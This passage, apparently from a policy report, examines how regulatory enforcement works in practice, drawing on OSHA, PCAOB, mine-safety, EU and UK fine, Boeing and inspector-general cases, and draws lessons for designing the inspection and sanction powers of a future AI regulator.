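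Publicity led neighbouring workplaces to improve where unions were strong, but had no effect on them in areas with few unionised workplaces. Johnson's explanation is that workers used the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acted to avoid trouble with their staff. AI researchers are mostly not in unions, but they are expensive to replace and can leave for a competitor, which might give them similar power. It is unclear whether they would use it over a missed safety check.

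A press release also takes effect before any appeal. In 2015, OSHA publicised proposed fines of $273,000 against the chemical company DuPont after four workers died at a Texas plant. David Michaels, then head of OSHA, said that DuPont's chief executive came to see him because of the press release. A tribunal that later cancels a fine cannot undo the publicity. Publicity is therefore useful against a company that appeals to gain time, but especially harmful when the inspector is wrong. Johnson reports that the first Trump administration ended the policy.

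### The cap on workplace-safety fines

OSHA's maximum fines are low for a large company. A memorandum from OSHA (2026) sets the limit at $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. An employer who fails to correct a violation can be fined another $16,550 a day, generally for no more than 30 days, for a total of $496,500. A developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion takes in $165,514 in less than five minutes. Fines for several violations at one site can add up to more, as they did at DuPont.

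Actual fines are often far lower than the maximum. Since July 2025, employers with up to 25 staff have qualified for a 70% reduction, which previously applied only to those with ten or fewer. With every available reduction, the fine for a serious violation can fall to $1,085.

These maximums should rise with inflation every year, but they did not in 2026. The law ties the increase to the consumer price index for the previous October, which officials could not produce because of the 2025 government shutdown. The law provides no alternative, so the caps lost value in real terms. A cap set as a percentage of turnover avoids this problem because it does not need a yearly inflation adjustment.

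Congress had ordered a much larger increase in 2015. *OSHA Penalties Won't Increase in 2026* (Dave Johnson, 2026) gives the new limits as $12,471 for a serious violation and $124,709 for a wilful or repeated one, about 78% above the old ones. The higher limits took effect in August 2016, at the same time in every state where OSHA enforces the law itself, so their impact is hard to isolate. States with their own safety agencies had to raise their limits too, and a researcher could compare those that acted early with those that delayed.

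According to Shimshack and Ward, Sarah Stafford found in 2002 that hazardous waste violations fell after US regulators raised the maximum penalty. She compared violations before and after the change but had no data on the fines regulators actually imposed. Her finding suggests that companies respond to the cap itself, but it doesn't show how much of that response would last if regulators never used the higher limit.

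### What access does to audits

Pollution and safety inspectors in these studies had a legal right to enter. The effect of access is easier to see in accounting, because some countries kept US inspectors out for years. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms based abroad. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor did enough work to support its opinion.

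Many governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, often because of sovereignty or secrecy laws. Britain and Switzerland agreed to inspections in 2011, Germany in 2012 and France in 2013. Throughout this period, foreign companies could list their shares in New York whether or not the PCAOB could inspect their auditors, so researchers could compare companies whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not.

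In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries where the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect them with auditors in countries where it could not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Because the study compared auditors by whether inspectors could come, the improvement did not require a visit to every firm. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020), Nemit Shroff found that foreign companies raised more outside finance and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. Lenders and shareholders apparently trusted a company's accounts more once its auditor had been inspected.

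Countries that refused to admit inspectors may have differed from those that admitted them in other ways that also affect audits. Auditors who issue more warnings are not necessarily more accurate, since a nervous auditor might warn too often. The PCAOB can also discipline the firms it inspects, so the studies measure the combined effect of access and the threat of punishment. They offer little guidance on what an AI evaluator would achieve with access alone.

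### How the threat of a trading ban opened China

China resisted inspections longer than any other major country. It treated audit papers as possible state secrets, and over a decade of negotiations produced no full inspections. In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans U.S. trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. A year later, the PCAOB formally declared that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put well over a hundred companies at risk of a trading ban.

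In August 2022, the Chinese authorities signed an agreement allowing the PCAOB to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the staff involved. To test these promises, the PCAOB sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong between September and November, and in December it announced that it had full access. Congress then shortened the period before a ban from three years to two, in case China withdrew that access.

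The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, revealed problems that the lack of access had hidden. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. Eight audits are too few to estimate how common such problems were, and the sample was probably skewed because inspectors usually choose riskier audits.

The threat worked without Congress having to carry it out. It was credible because the law left officials little discretion once access had failed for long enough, and because a ban would have cost Chinese companies far more than any fine on their auditors. A ban would also have cost shareholders money, as well as companies that had no say in the dispute. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They cited listing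 costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also let them avoid later inspections of their audits. An AI law that made access a condition of selling a model would likewise give developers a strong reason to admit inspectors, but some might withdraw from the market instead.

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Senate dropped the provision. China's agreement was with the PCAOB, so the SEC might have had to negotiate access again.

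## What enforcement files show about appeals and suspended sanctions

China admitted the PCAOB's inspectors before anyone had to defend a trading ban in court. Most sanctions meet more resistance. Agency and court case files show what companies do when a finding starts to cost them money, and how much of the original penalty remains at the end.

### Why coal mine operators began to contest their fines

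In 2006, accidents at three US coal mines killed 19 miners. Congress responded with the MINER Act, which set minimum fines for serious neglect and allowed fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which must inspect every underground mine four times a year, raised most of its other fines in March 2007. An operator can contest a citation before a separate body, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, and pays nothing until the case is over.

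The figures below come from the testimony of Joseph Main, then head of MSHA, in the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (2010).

| Year | Violations cited | Fines proposed | Share of violations contested | Share of fines contested | Citations contested | Contested citations that became final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | $24.9 million | 6% | 29% | 7,200 | 7,182 |
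| 2006 | 140,000 | $35.1 million | 7% | 35% | 10,036 | 6,071 |
| 2007 | 145,000 | $74.5 million | 15% | 54% | 19,546 | 7,574 |
| 2008 | 174,000 | $194.2 million | 24% | 69% | 46,792 | 13,456 |
| 2009 | 175,000 | $141.2 million | 27% | 66% | 46,526 | 20,393 |

Over the five years, operators contested about 75,000 more citations than the system resolved. By February 2010 the backlog had reached about 82,000 violations in 16,000 cases, up from 2,100 cases in 2006. The average contested citation took 374 days to resolve in 2006 and 587 days in 2009. The commission had ten judges, and its chairman, Mary Lu Jordan, testified that the average judge's caseload had risen from 176 to 746. Many cases were a year old before they had a judge.

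The two parties in Congress disagreed about the cause of the rise. Glenn Thompson, a Republican, blamed MSHA, which in February 2008 had suspended most of the informal meetings where operators could dispute a citation before it led to a fine. After that, a formal contest was often the only way to get a hearing. George Miller, the Democratic chairman, replied that the rise had begun a year earlier. The table partly supports both views. The contested share doubled in 2007, when fines rose but the meetings continued, and it rose by another nine percentage points in 2008.

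Few of the contested citations were outright mistakes. Main said the parties usually agreed that a violation had happened and argued about how serious it was or how negligent the operator had been. MSHA and the commission threw out about 0.5% of citations in 2009, or roughly 875. Even if all of these had been contested, they would equal only about 4% of the number of contested citations that became final that year.

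An operator could gain from contesting a citation that was basically correct. Delay alone saved a little, since waiting 587 days at a 10% annual return lowers the real cost of a fine by about 14%. A settlement could save more. In *Secretary of Labor v. Aracoma Coal Company, Inc* (Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, 2010), the operator paid $1.7 million instead of the proposed $2.8 million, in a group of cases dating back to 2006. The reduction may reflect weak citations, or a wish to clear the docket. Contesting a citation also kept the next fine low, according to the miners' union's statement to the House Committee on Education and Labor (2010), because repeat offenders were supposed to pay more but a violation counted as a previous offence only once it was final.

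### The sanction that waited for final orders

The biggest advantage of contesting was avoiding the strongest sanction available to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). A 1977 law lets MSHA declare that a mine has a "pattern of violations" if it keeps committing "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness. After that, whenever inspectors find another such violation, MSHA orders miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it. Congress had in mind mines like Scotia in Kentucky, where explosions in 1976 killed 23 miners and three inspectors. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), Scotia's operator used to correct each violation and then let it happen again.

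MSHA took 13 years to write rules for this power, and in 1990 it added two limits that the law did not require. It would count only violations that had become final, and it would warn a mine before declaring a pattern. Critics of the draft predicted that operators would contest every serious citation. MSHA replied that such a severe sanction called for clear notice.

The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes how MSHA screened mines for pattern status. Until 2007, MSHA's local offices did the screening and never put a mine on pattern status. Between 2007 and 2009, a computer program flagged 89 mines, and MSHA sent warning letters to 68 of them. After a further inspection, local managers recommended nine mines for pattern status, but MSHA did not enforce it against any of them. At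 three of the nine, the review commission had modified the underlying citations. At three more, MSHA had downgraded citations after talks with Labor Department lawyers, who expected operators to challenge them. The inspector general also reran the screening on data from May 2010. The program flagged 16 mines when it counted only final orders and 91 when it also counted contested citations.

Yet the warning letters seem to have worked well. Of the 65 mines that MSHA monitored after a letter, 61 either cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30% or brought it down to the national average. After two more inspections, 85% still met one of those targets. MSHA also left out ten mines because managers limited how many each office could take on. The inspector general could follow eight of them, and only three had improved as much by the next inspection.

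This comparison is better than most in enforcement files because the limit came from a shortage of staff, not from the mines' safety. But eight mines are very few, and local managers chose which ones to leave out. MSHA also later calculated that 13 of the 62 operators that received letters slipped back far enough within about two years to warrant a second one.

A warning letter of this kind works much like a suspended sanction. MSHA had already built its case and promised to act unless the mine improved by a fixed date. It also sent inspectors back within about three months to check, and in Harrington's model such follow-up checks provide most of the leverage.

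### Upper Big Branch and the rule change of 2013

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine did not have pattern status and had not received a warning letter in the latest round. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010), a software error had caused the screening program to skip eight citations that the owner, Massey Energy, had neither paid nor contested. With those included, the mine would very likely have received a letter in October 2009. The department said the mine would have avoided pattern status anyway, because it had cut its serious violations by nearly 65% by December.

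Massey's appeals may have mattered more than the software. NBC News' *Feds* reports that officials conceded the mine would have shown a pattern of violations if MSHA had counted the citations Massey was contesting. The rule that only final orders count therefore probably kept a very dangerous mine out of the toughest category.

It is much harder to show that pattern status would have prevented the explosion. It would have let inspectors order miners out of any area where they found a serious violation, but they would still have had to find the violation. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Internal Review of MSHA's Actions at the Upper Big Branch Mine-South* (2012) concluded that the company warned its foremen of inspections so that they could correct violations before inspectors got underground, recorded hazards in its private production reports instead of the official books, and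 intimidated miners into keeping quiet.

Some of the evidence that inspectors did collect came back too late. On 15 March, an inspector sampled the crushed limestone that operators spread to stop coal dust from exploding. The laboratory finished its tests two days after the disaster, which MSHA later described as a massive coal dust explosion. One of the eight testable samples failed.

In 2013, MSHA dropped both limits it had imposed on itself in 1990. Main, still in charge, said in Claims Journal's *MSHA to Publish Pattern of Violations Final Rule* (2013) that the agency should not have to wait "for months, or even years" for contested citations to become final. Operators objected that they would now face a closure order without warning or a hearing, possibly because of inaccurate data. MSHA answered that operators could check their standing online every month, meet the local manager to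 correct errors, and ask for quick temporary relief from a closure order. In effect, MSHA moved most of the protection for operators from before the sanction to after it.

The change had two drawbacks. It ended the warning letters, the part of the system with the best record, and it gave operators a new decision to contest. Brody Mining, one of the first companies to receive a pattern notice under the new rule, challenged the rule before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which let it stand in 2014. Brody then contested every order that followed from the notice, more than 100 in all. Pit & Quarry's *The pattern of violations game* recounts that a judge held that MSHA had to declare at the outset what made up the alleged pattern and how it had applied its criteria. An AI authority that wants to treat repeat offenders more harshly could avoid part of a similar dispute by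 publishing in advance how it will count unfinished cases.

### Fixing the hazard during the appeal

A mine operator that contests a citation must still correct the hazard by the inspector's deadline. If it does not, MSHA can order miners out of the area. Both sides at the 2010 hearing accepted this. Main said the backlog had severely weakened fines as a deterrent but had not affected MSHA's ability to get hazards corrected.

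Congress wrote the opposite rule for ordinary workplaces. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, if an employer contests a citation in good faith and not only to gain time, the period for correcting the hazard does not start until the case is final. Suppose OSHA gives a factory 30 days to put a guard on a metal press. If the factory contests the citation in good faith and loses after 18 months, it still has the full 30 days to install the guard. OSHA can ask a federal court to intervene sooner only if the danger is imminent.

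The argument for the workplace rule is that some corrections are expensive and permanent. An employer that rebuilds a production line and then wins its appeal cannot get the money back. The argument against it is that workers bear the risk during the appeal, while the employer keeps what it saves by delaying the correction. In the earlier worked example, those savings more than doubled the fine needed for deterrence.

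The chance to delay correction does not seem to cause mass appeals by itself. Safety+Health's *Under review* notes that the commission that hears workplace cases had no backlog like the one in mining, even though employers, unlike mine operators, could delay correction by contesting. A likely explanation is that most employers had less at stake, because OSHA's fines were low and the agency had no equivalent of pattern status.

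The mining rule would suit many AI safeguards. For example, a developer can turn a monitor back on within hours and turn it off again if it wins its appeal. An order to retrain a model would be more like the production line, so a legislator might want to let a judge suspend it.

### Secret hearings and automatic stays for auditors

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, has to wait for its sanctions to take effect, even when they are meant to protect the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 lets it fine a firm up to $15 million for each violation, and an individual up to $750,000, if the misconduct was intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent. For other violations the caps are $2 million and $100,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adjusts all four caps for inflation. The original $15 million is less than seven hours of turnover for the developer in the earlier examples,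 which has an annual turnover of $20 billion. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest fine up to then, over cheating in training exams.

The PCAOB can also suspend auditors or expel a firm from the market. Its hearings are closed unless the board finds good reason to open them and the accused agrees. An auditor who loses can ask the SEC to review the decision, and the request automatically puts the sanction on hold unless the SEC orders otherwise. The PCAOB cannot announce the sanction until the hold ends.

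A case can therefore go on for years while clients and investors know nothing about it. The PCAOB opened proceedings in 2012 against Kabani & Company, a small California firm whose staff had altered audit papers before an inspection. It ruled against the firm in January 2015, and the SEC upheld the decision in March 2017. In another case, the PCAOB complained that Gately & Associates had issued 29 more audit reports while fighting its expulsion.

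The PCAOB has asked Congress to open its hearings to the public, arguing that secrecy gives auditors a reason to prolong a case they expect to lose. Defenders of the present system point out that an auditor's business depends on its reputation. Clients may leave as soon as they hear of an accusation, and may not return if it turns out to be false.

Mark Laccetti's case shows why auditors value the stay. The PCAOB fined Laccetti, a partner at Ernst & Young, $85,000 and suspended him for two years over an audit of a drug company's 2004 accounts. The SEC upheld the decision in 2016. In 2018 a federal appeals court cancelled the penalties because the PCAOB had not let him bring an accounting expert to an interview during the investigation. If the suspension had started when the PCAOB ruled in January 2015, he would have finished serving it more than a year before he won.

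Congress could instead follow British safety law, which automatically suspends only the less urgent orders during an appeal. Auditors would then not have to pay fines until the SEC finished its review, but an auditor facing expulsion would have to ask for a stay and explain why the public would be safe in the meantime.

### How far fines fall

Companies can get a proposed fine reduced before any appeal. In July 2019 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183.4 million after hackers stole the details of about 400,000 customers. A day later it proposed a fine of £99.2 million for the hotel group Marriott, where hackers had been inside a guest database for years. Both companies sent long written objections. In October 2020 the ICO fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million, and neither company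 appealed.

The ICO took only £4 million off each fine because of the pandemic, according to its penalty notices, although many people attribute the reductions to the pandemic, which had devastated airlines and hotels. For British Airways, the ICO first settled on a new starting figure of £30 million, which accounted for about 94% of the total reduction. It then took off £6 million because the airline had cooperated and improved its security, and £4 million for the pandemic. The ICO had based its first proposal on an unpublished internal procedure that relied heavily on turnover, and it abandoned this procedure after British Airways objected.

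The European Commission's case against the chip maker Intel went through every stage that the ICO avoided. According to LexBlog, the Commission opened an investigation in 2004 after complaints from Intel's rival AMD. In 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers loyalty rebates and for "naked restrictions", which Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* describes as payments to computer makers to cancel or postpone machines with AMD chips.

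The EU's General Court upheld the whole fine in 2014. Intel appealed to the higher Court of Justice and won in 2017, according to Monckton Chambers' *General Court reduces fine on Intel by € 140 million* (2025), which gives the view of Intel's barristers. The case went back to the General Court, which in 2022 annulled the findings on rebates but let those on naked restrictions stand (Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market*). The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions in 2023. The General Court upheld that decision in December 2025 but cut the fine by about €140 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025).

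| Case | First figure | Final figure | Reduction | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways | £183.4 million | £20 million | 89% | 15 months |
| Marriott | £99.2 million | £18.4 million | 81% | 16 months |
| Intel | €1,060 million | €237 million | 78% | 16½ years |
| Aracoma Coal | $2.8 million | $1.7 million | 39% | Up to 4 years |

### Errors corrected and deterrence lost

A fine can be cut by 80% without losing 80% of its deterrent effect. If a court cancels a fine for something the company was allowed to do, or that the authority failed to prove, other companies learn that staying within the law protects them. In the Intel case, the court gave reasons for both reductions, which divide roughly along these lines. Of the €823 million removed, €684 million (83%) was cancelled along with the findings on rebates, which the Commission had failed to prove. The other €139 million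 came off the fine for conduct that Intel had committed, because the judges thought the Commission had overstated how long it lasted and how much it covered.

The clearer loss is time, since Intel's illegal payments ended in 2007 and the fine for them was still changing 18 years later. Intel did not profit from the delay the way mine operators did, because it had paid the original fine in 2009. When the court annulled the fine in 2022, the Commission had to repay it, and Intel claimed about €593 million in interest. Making companies pay before their appeals are decided removes the reward for a hopeless appeal, but it makes the authority's mistakes very expensive.

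The British cases are harder to interpret because no judge ruled on them. If the unpublished procedure was unlawful or gave absurd results, the ICO corrected an error in 15 months at little cost. But it may instead have lowered a defensible fine because it feared years of litigation against companies with excellent lawyers. British Airways' final fine was about 0.16% of its turnover, though the law allowed up to 4%. Either way, an AI authority that publishes its method for calculating fines before its first case would give companies one less thing to challenge.

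### The right to a jury

In the United States, a company can challenge an agency's right to impose a fine as well as the size of the fine. The SEC used to try many fraud cases before its own judges, and it fined a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm $300,000 this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that imposing the fine this way violated the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trials in civil cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the ruling means the SEC cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud through an in-house hearing.

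The telephone companies AT&T and Verizon soon tried to extend the ruling. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered them to pay more than $100 million for failing to protect their customers' location data. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) explains that both companies went to appeals courts instead of waiting for the Justice Department to sue them for the money. One court threw out AT&T's fine, and another upheld Verizon's.

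The Supreme Court settled the conflict on 4 June 2026, ruling eight to one for the FCC (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026)). But it did so by finding that the FCC's orders have very little force. Chief Justice Roberts treated them as statements of the agency's views that do not settle the dispute, and companies need not pay right away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). A company owes the money only after the government sues and wins before a jury that considers the case afresh.

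AT&T and Verizon had already paid. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that the decision punished them for obeying an order they had believed was binding. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) notes that the majority declined to decide whether the companies were owed a refund on the ground that the orders had misled them. After this ruling, a company has good reason not to pay until it is sued.

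A jury trial is the fullest review a company can get, because the agency's findings do not bind the jurors. It is also slow, and it adds another official who can drop the case. In the earlier example, the fine had a 70% chance of surviving an appeal. If the Justice Department sued in only 60% of cases and won 70% of those, the fine needed to deter the breach would rise from $238 million to about $396 million.

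The two rulings do not require a jury for every fine. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed OSHA to impose penalties without a jury because Congress had created safety duties that did not exist in the common law, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule that decision. A fine for failing to run a required AI safety test looks more like the penalties in *Atlas Roofing*, but an agency might well need a jury to impose a fine for lying to the public about the result, since that looks more like fraud.

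### Boeing's suspended prosecution

The longest recent test of a suspended sanction against a large company began in January 2021, when the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government by deceiving regulators about a flight-control system on the 737 Max. Two crashes of the plane had killed 346 people. The department signed a deferred prosecution agreement with Boeing the same day (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025). Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and to improve its systems for preventing fraud. The department would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. The agreement had no independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress.

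Two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department ended, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. In May 2024, the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay a second fine of $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. The judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected that deal in December, partly because of how the parties planned to choose the monitor.

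The new agreement in May 2025 was milder. The Justice Department dropped the prosecution, and Boeing promised to pay or invest about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025). O'Connor dismissed the case in November. He warned that the deal would not ensure the safety of the flying public, but held that he could not refuse the dismissal merely because he disagreed with the government (ArcaMax).

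The victims' families had no more success. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled in March 2026 that the department had respected their rights. In May it declined to reconsider, according to Curley (2026) in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge to the first agreement premature in 2023 and now called it too late. He is not neutral, but the sequence shows how a settlement can go entirely unreviewed when the only people who object are not parties to it.

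The threat of prosecution got the Justice Department a second fine and several hundred million dollars of spending on compliance and safety without a trial, and Boeing had little room to dispute facts it had admitted in 2021. But the department never obtained a conviction. Five years after the first agreement, Boeing is under another, made in 2025, and avoids prosecution as long as it complies, according to ch-aviation.

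The weak point was the choice of penalties. The law capped the fine for the original charge at $487.2 million, twice the gain from the offence, and Boeing had paid half of that in 2021. The other half was worth little more than a day of its sales. A conviction could have endangered its military contracts, which would have hurt both Boeing and the government as its customer. Prosecutors lacked the intermediate penalties in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. They could also negotiate again whenever they liked, unlike the officials who would have had to enforce the trading ban on Chinese companies.

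Boeing also differs from the coal mines that improved after a warning letter. MSHA's inspectors went back within months and counted violations, while the Justice Department relied largely on what Boeing told it. Harrington's model would predict the difference, but Boeing is only one company, and nobody knows how it would have behaved without an agreement.

### Which cases reach the files

Companies choose what to contest, so contested cases are not typical. Even at the height of the mining backlog, operators accepted 73% of violations without a formal contest. In the 2009 figures, the average proposed fine was about $1,970 for a contested violation and about $380 for an uncontested one. Ten corporations and their subsidiaries accounted for 39% of the contested violations in the backlog. We would therefore learn much more from commission decisions about large operators facing serious penalties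 than about small quarries that paid the fine and fixed the problem.

The European and British cases are even more unusual. Journalists and lawyers wrote about Intel and British Airways because the fines first announced were enormous, and larger fines leave more room for reduction. An average of such cases would exaggerate how much companies usually gain by objecting. This bias may matter less for AI, since the developers under inspection will be few, rich and well advised, and nearly every fine will be worth contesting.

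The files also leave out cases that officials decide in advance not to pursue. If an agency doesn't cite a company because it expects to lose, the company has nothing to appeal. The three coal mines that escaped pattern status after government lawyers reviewed the citations are known only because an inspector general later asked why.

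## What happens when inspectors can report but not punish

The inspector general who asked about those three mines could not reopen a citation or discipline anyone at MSHA. The office published its report in 2010, and MSHA dropped the rule about final orders three years later. By then the 29 deaths at Upper Big Branch had given the agency another strong reason to change, so it is hard to tell how much the report contributed.

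An inspector who can only report depends on readers who have both the power and a reason to act. Governments still rely on such inspectors to monitor their own departments, investigate air crashes and check nuclear sites.

### How inspectors general work

Congress created the modern system of federal inspectors general in the Inspector General Act of 1978. An inspector general works inside a federal agency and looks for fraud, waste and abuse. Inspectors general can see the agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders such as contractors. Most cannot force outsiders to testify, so an official who resigns can usually stop answering questions. Inspectors general who suspect a crime must tell the Attorney General, and prosecutors decide what to do. Other findings go into a report, with recommendations that the agency may reject.

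Each inspector general reports to both the agency head and Congress. The head has general supervision of the office but cannot stop an audit or investigation, with some exceptions for sensitive subjects such as national security. Twice a year the inspector general sends the head a report, which the head must forward to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the text. Ming censors reported only to the emperor, so an accusation failed if he sided with the accused minister.

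Inspectors general can report "particularly serious or flagrant" problems faster through a seven-day letter. The inspector general reports the problem to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the letter to Congress within seven days. In October 2019, the EPA's acting inspector general sent one because the agency's chief of staff had refused to cooperate fully with an audit and an investigation. Congress received the letter within a week, along with the agency's reply disputing it. Inspectors general rarely send these letters, perhaps because an agency head who expects one has good reason to settle the matter privately.

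The president may dismiss an inspector general at any time but must tell Congress why. The law has required 30 days' notice since 2008 and detailed, case-specific reasons since 2022. The notice period gives Congress a month to object and the inspector general a month to finish work in progress, but it does not prevent any dismissal.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general, including those of all but two cabinet agencies. Each received the same two-sentence email, which mentioned "changing priorities" (AccessWDUN, 2025). Congress received no notice. Senators asked the president for it, and CBS News reported eight months later that he had not replied.

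Eight of the 17 sued, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* summarises the case so far. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had almost certainly broken the Act, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. In a passage quoted by Law & Crime, she explained that he could give Congress the required notice and reasons, then lawfully remove them again after 30 days. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive (2025), and postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related case. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare to argue for judgment without a trial.

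The president has therefore faced no penalty so far for breaking the notice rule. If the court eventually awards each of the eight inspectors general a month's pay, on the theory that they lost only the notice period, the government, not the president, would pay a total of about $133,000, assuming salaries of $200,000. A rule that kept an inspector general in office until the notice period ended would work better, although the administration argues that even the existing rule intrudes on the president's constitutional powers.

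The effect of the dismissals on the inspectors' work is harder to show. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, found that in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, inspectors general at cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than in the same months of 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown during that half-year probably explains part of the fall. Report counts also miss changes in what the reports examine. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Trump replaced the inspector general with Cheryl Mason, who had been the secretary's senior adviser. An office led by a former adviser could publish as many audits as before while avoiding subjects that would embarrass the secretary.

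A government can also weaken these offices without dismissing anyone. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Trump administration put a hold on funding for the inspectors general's joint council in 2025. About 17% of the staff of the Justice Department's inspector general have left during Trump's second term, many through retirement or buyouts. Former employees told Reuters that fear of retribution had also limited investigations (*At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar*), while the office said it does not avoid difficult or controversial ones.

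The clearest example is the Federal Housing Finance Agency, although much of the account comes from a hostile outlet. Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* describes how the agency's director moved to cut his inspector general's fiscal 2027 budget by more than 60%. The office had earlier handled an investigation of his conduct. Its staff warned Congress that they would have to cut 70–80% of jobs and end essentially all criminal investigations. If the official under inspection controls the inspector's budget, a legal right to see every record is of little use.

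### *Trump v. Slaughter* and a future AI regulator

Commissioners at many US regulators used to have much stronger protection against removal than inspectors general. Congress allowed the president to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025, Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities.

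In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the president by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to the voters. Roberts pointed to three executive powers of the FTC: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing for penalties. An AI commission with these powers would almost certainly fall under the ruling, so the president could fire its members for pursuing a company he favoured. He could also fire them for pursuing a company without good reason, which is the accountability the majority wanted.

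The Court allowed one exception the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI regulator would have no similar history.

Congress might still be able to protect AI inspectors from removal by the president if they only study developers and publish what they find. Roberts noted that the Court had earlier contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress in making laws. But the Court did not decide whether Congress can protect such inspectors, and a broad sentence elsewhere in the opinion suggests that it may not be able to. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power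 and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes that sentence, which treats an agency as exercising executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. An inspector who forces a developer to hand over its logs might well be doing that. Congress may therefore be unable to give an AI inspector both protection from removal and the power to compel companies.

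Congress can still limit a president's influence through procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act. A supermajority rule would stop the president's party from closing an investigation by itself, but also from opening one. Under a minimum membership rule, a president who wants no inspections could fire enough members to stop the commission from acting.

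The courts are still working out how far the ruling goes. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court considered dismissals at two small boards in November 2026. A case about two dismissed immigration judges could matter more for inspectors. Their lawyer told CBS News (*Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*) that the government's argument might let the president fire any civil servant at will. That would include the engineers who inspect a developer as well as their commissioners. The ruling concerns the federal executive, so a state could still protect the head of its own AI agency from dismissal.

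### Accident investigation

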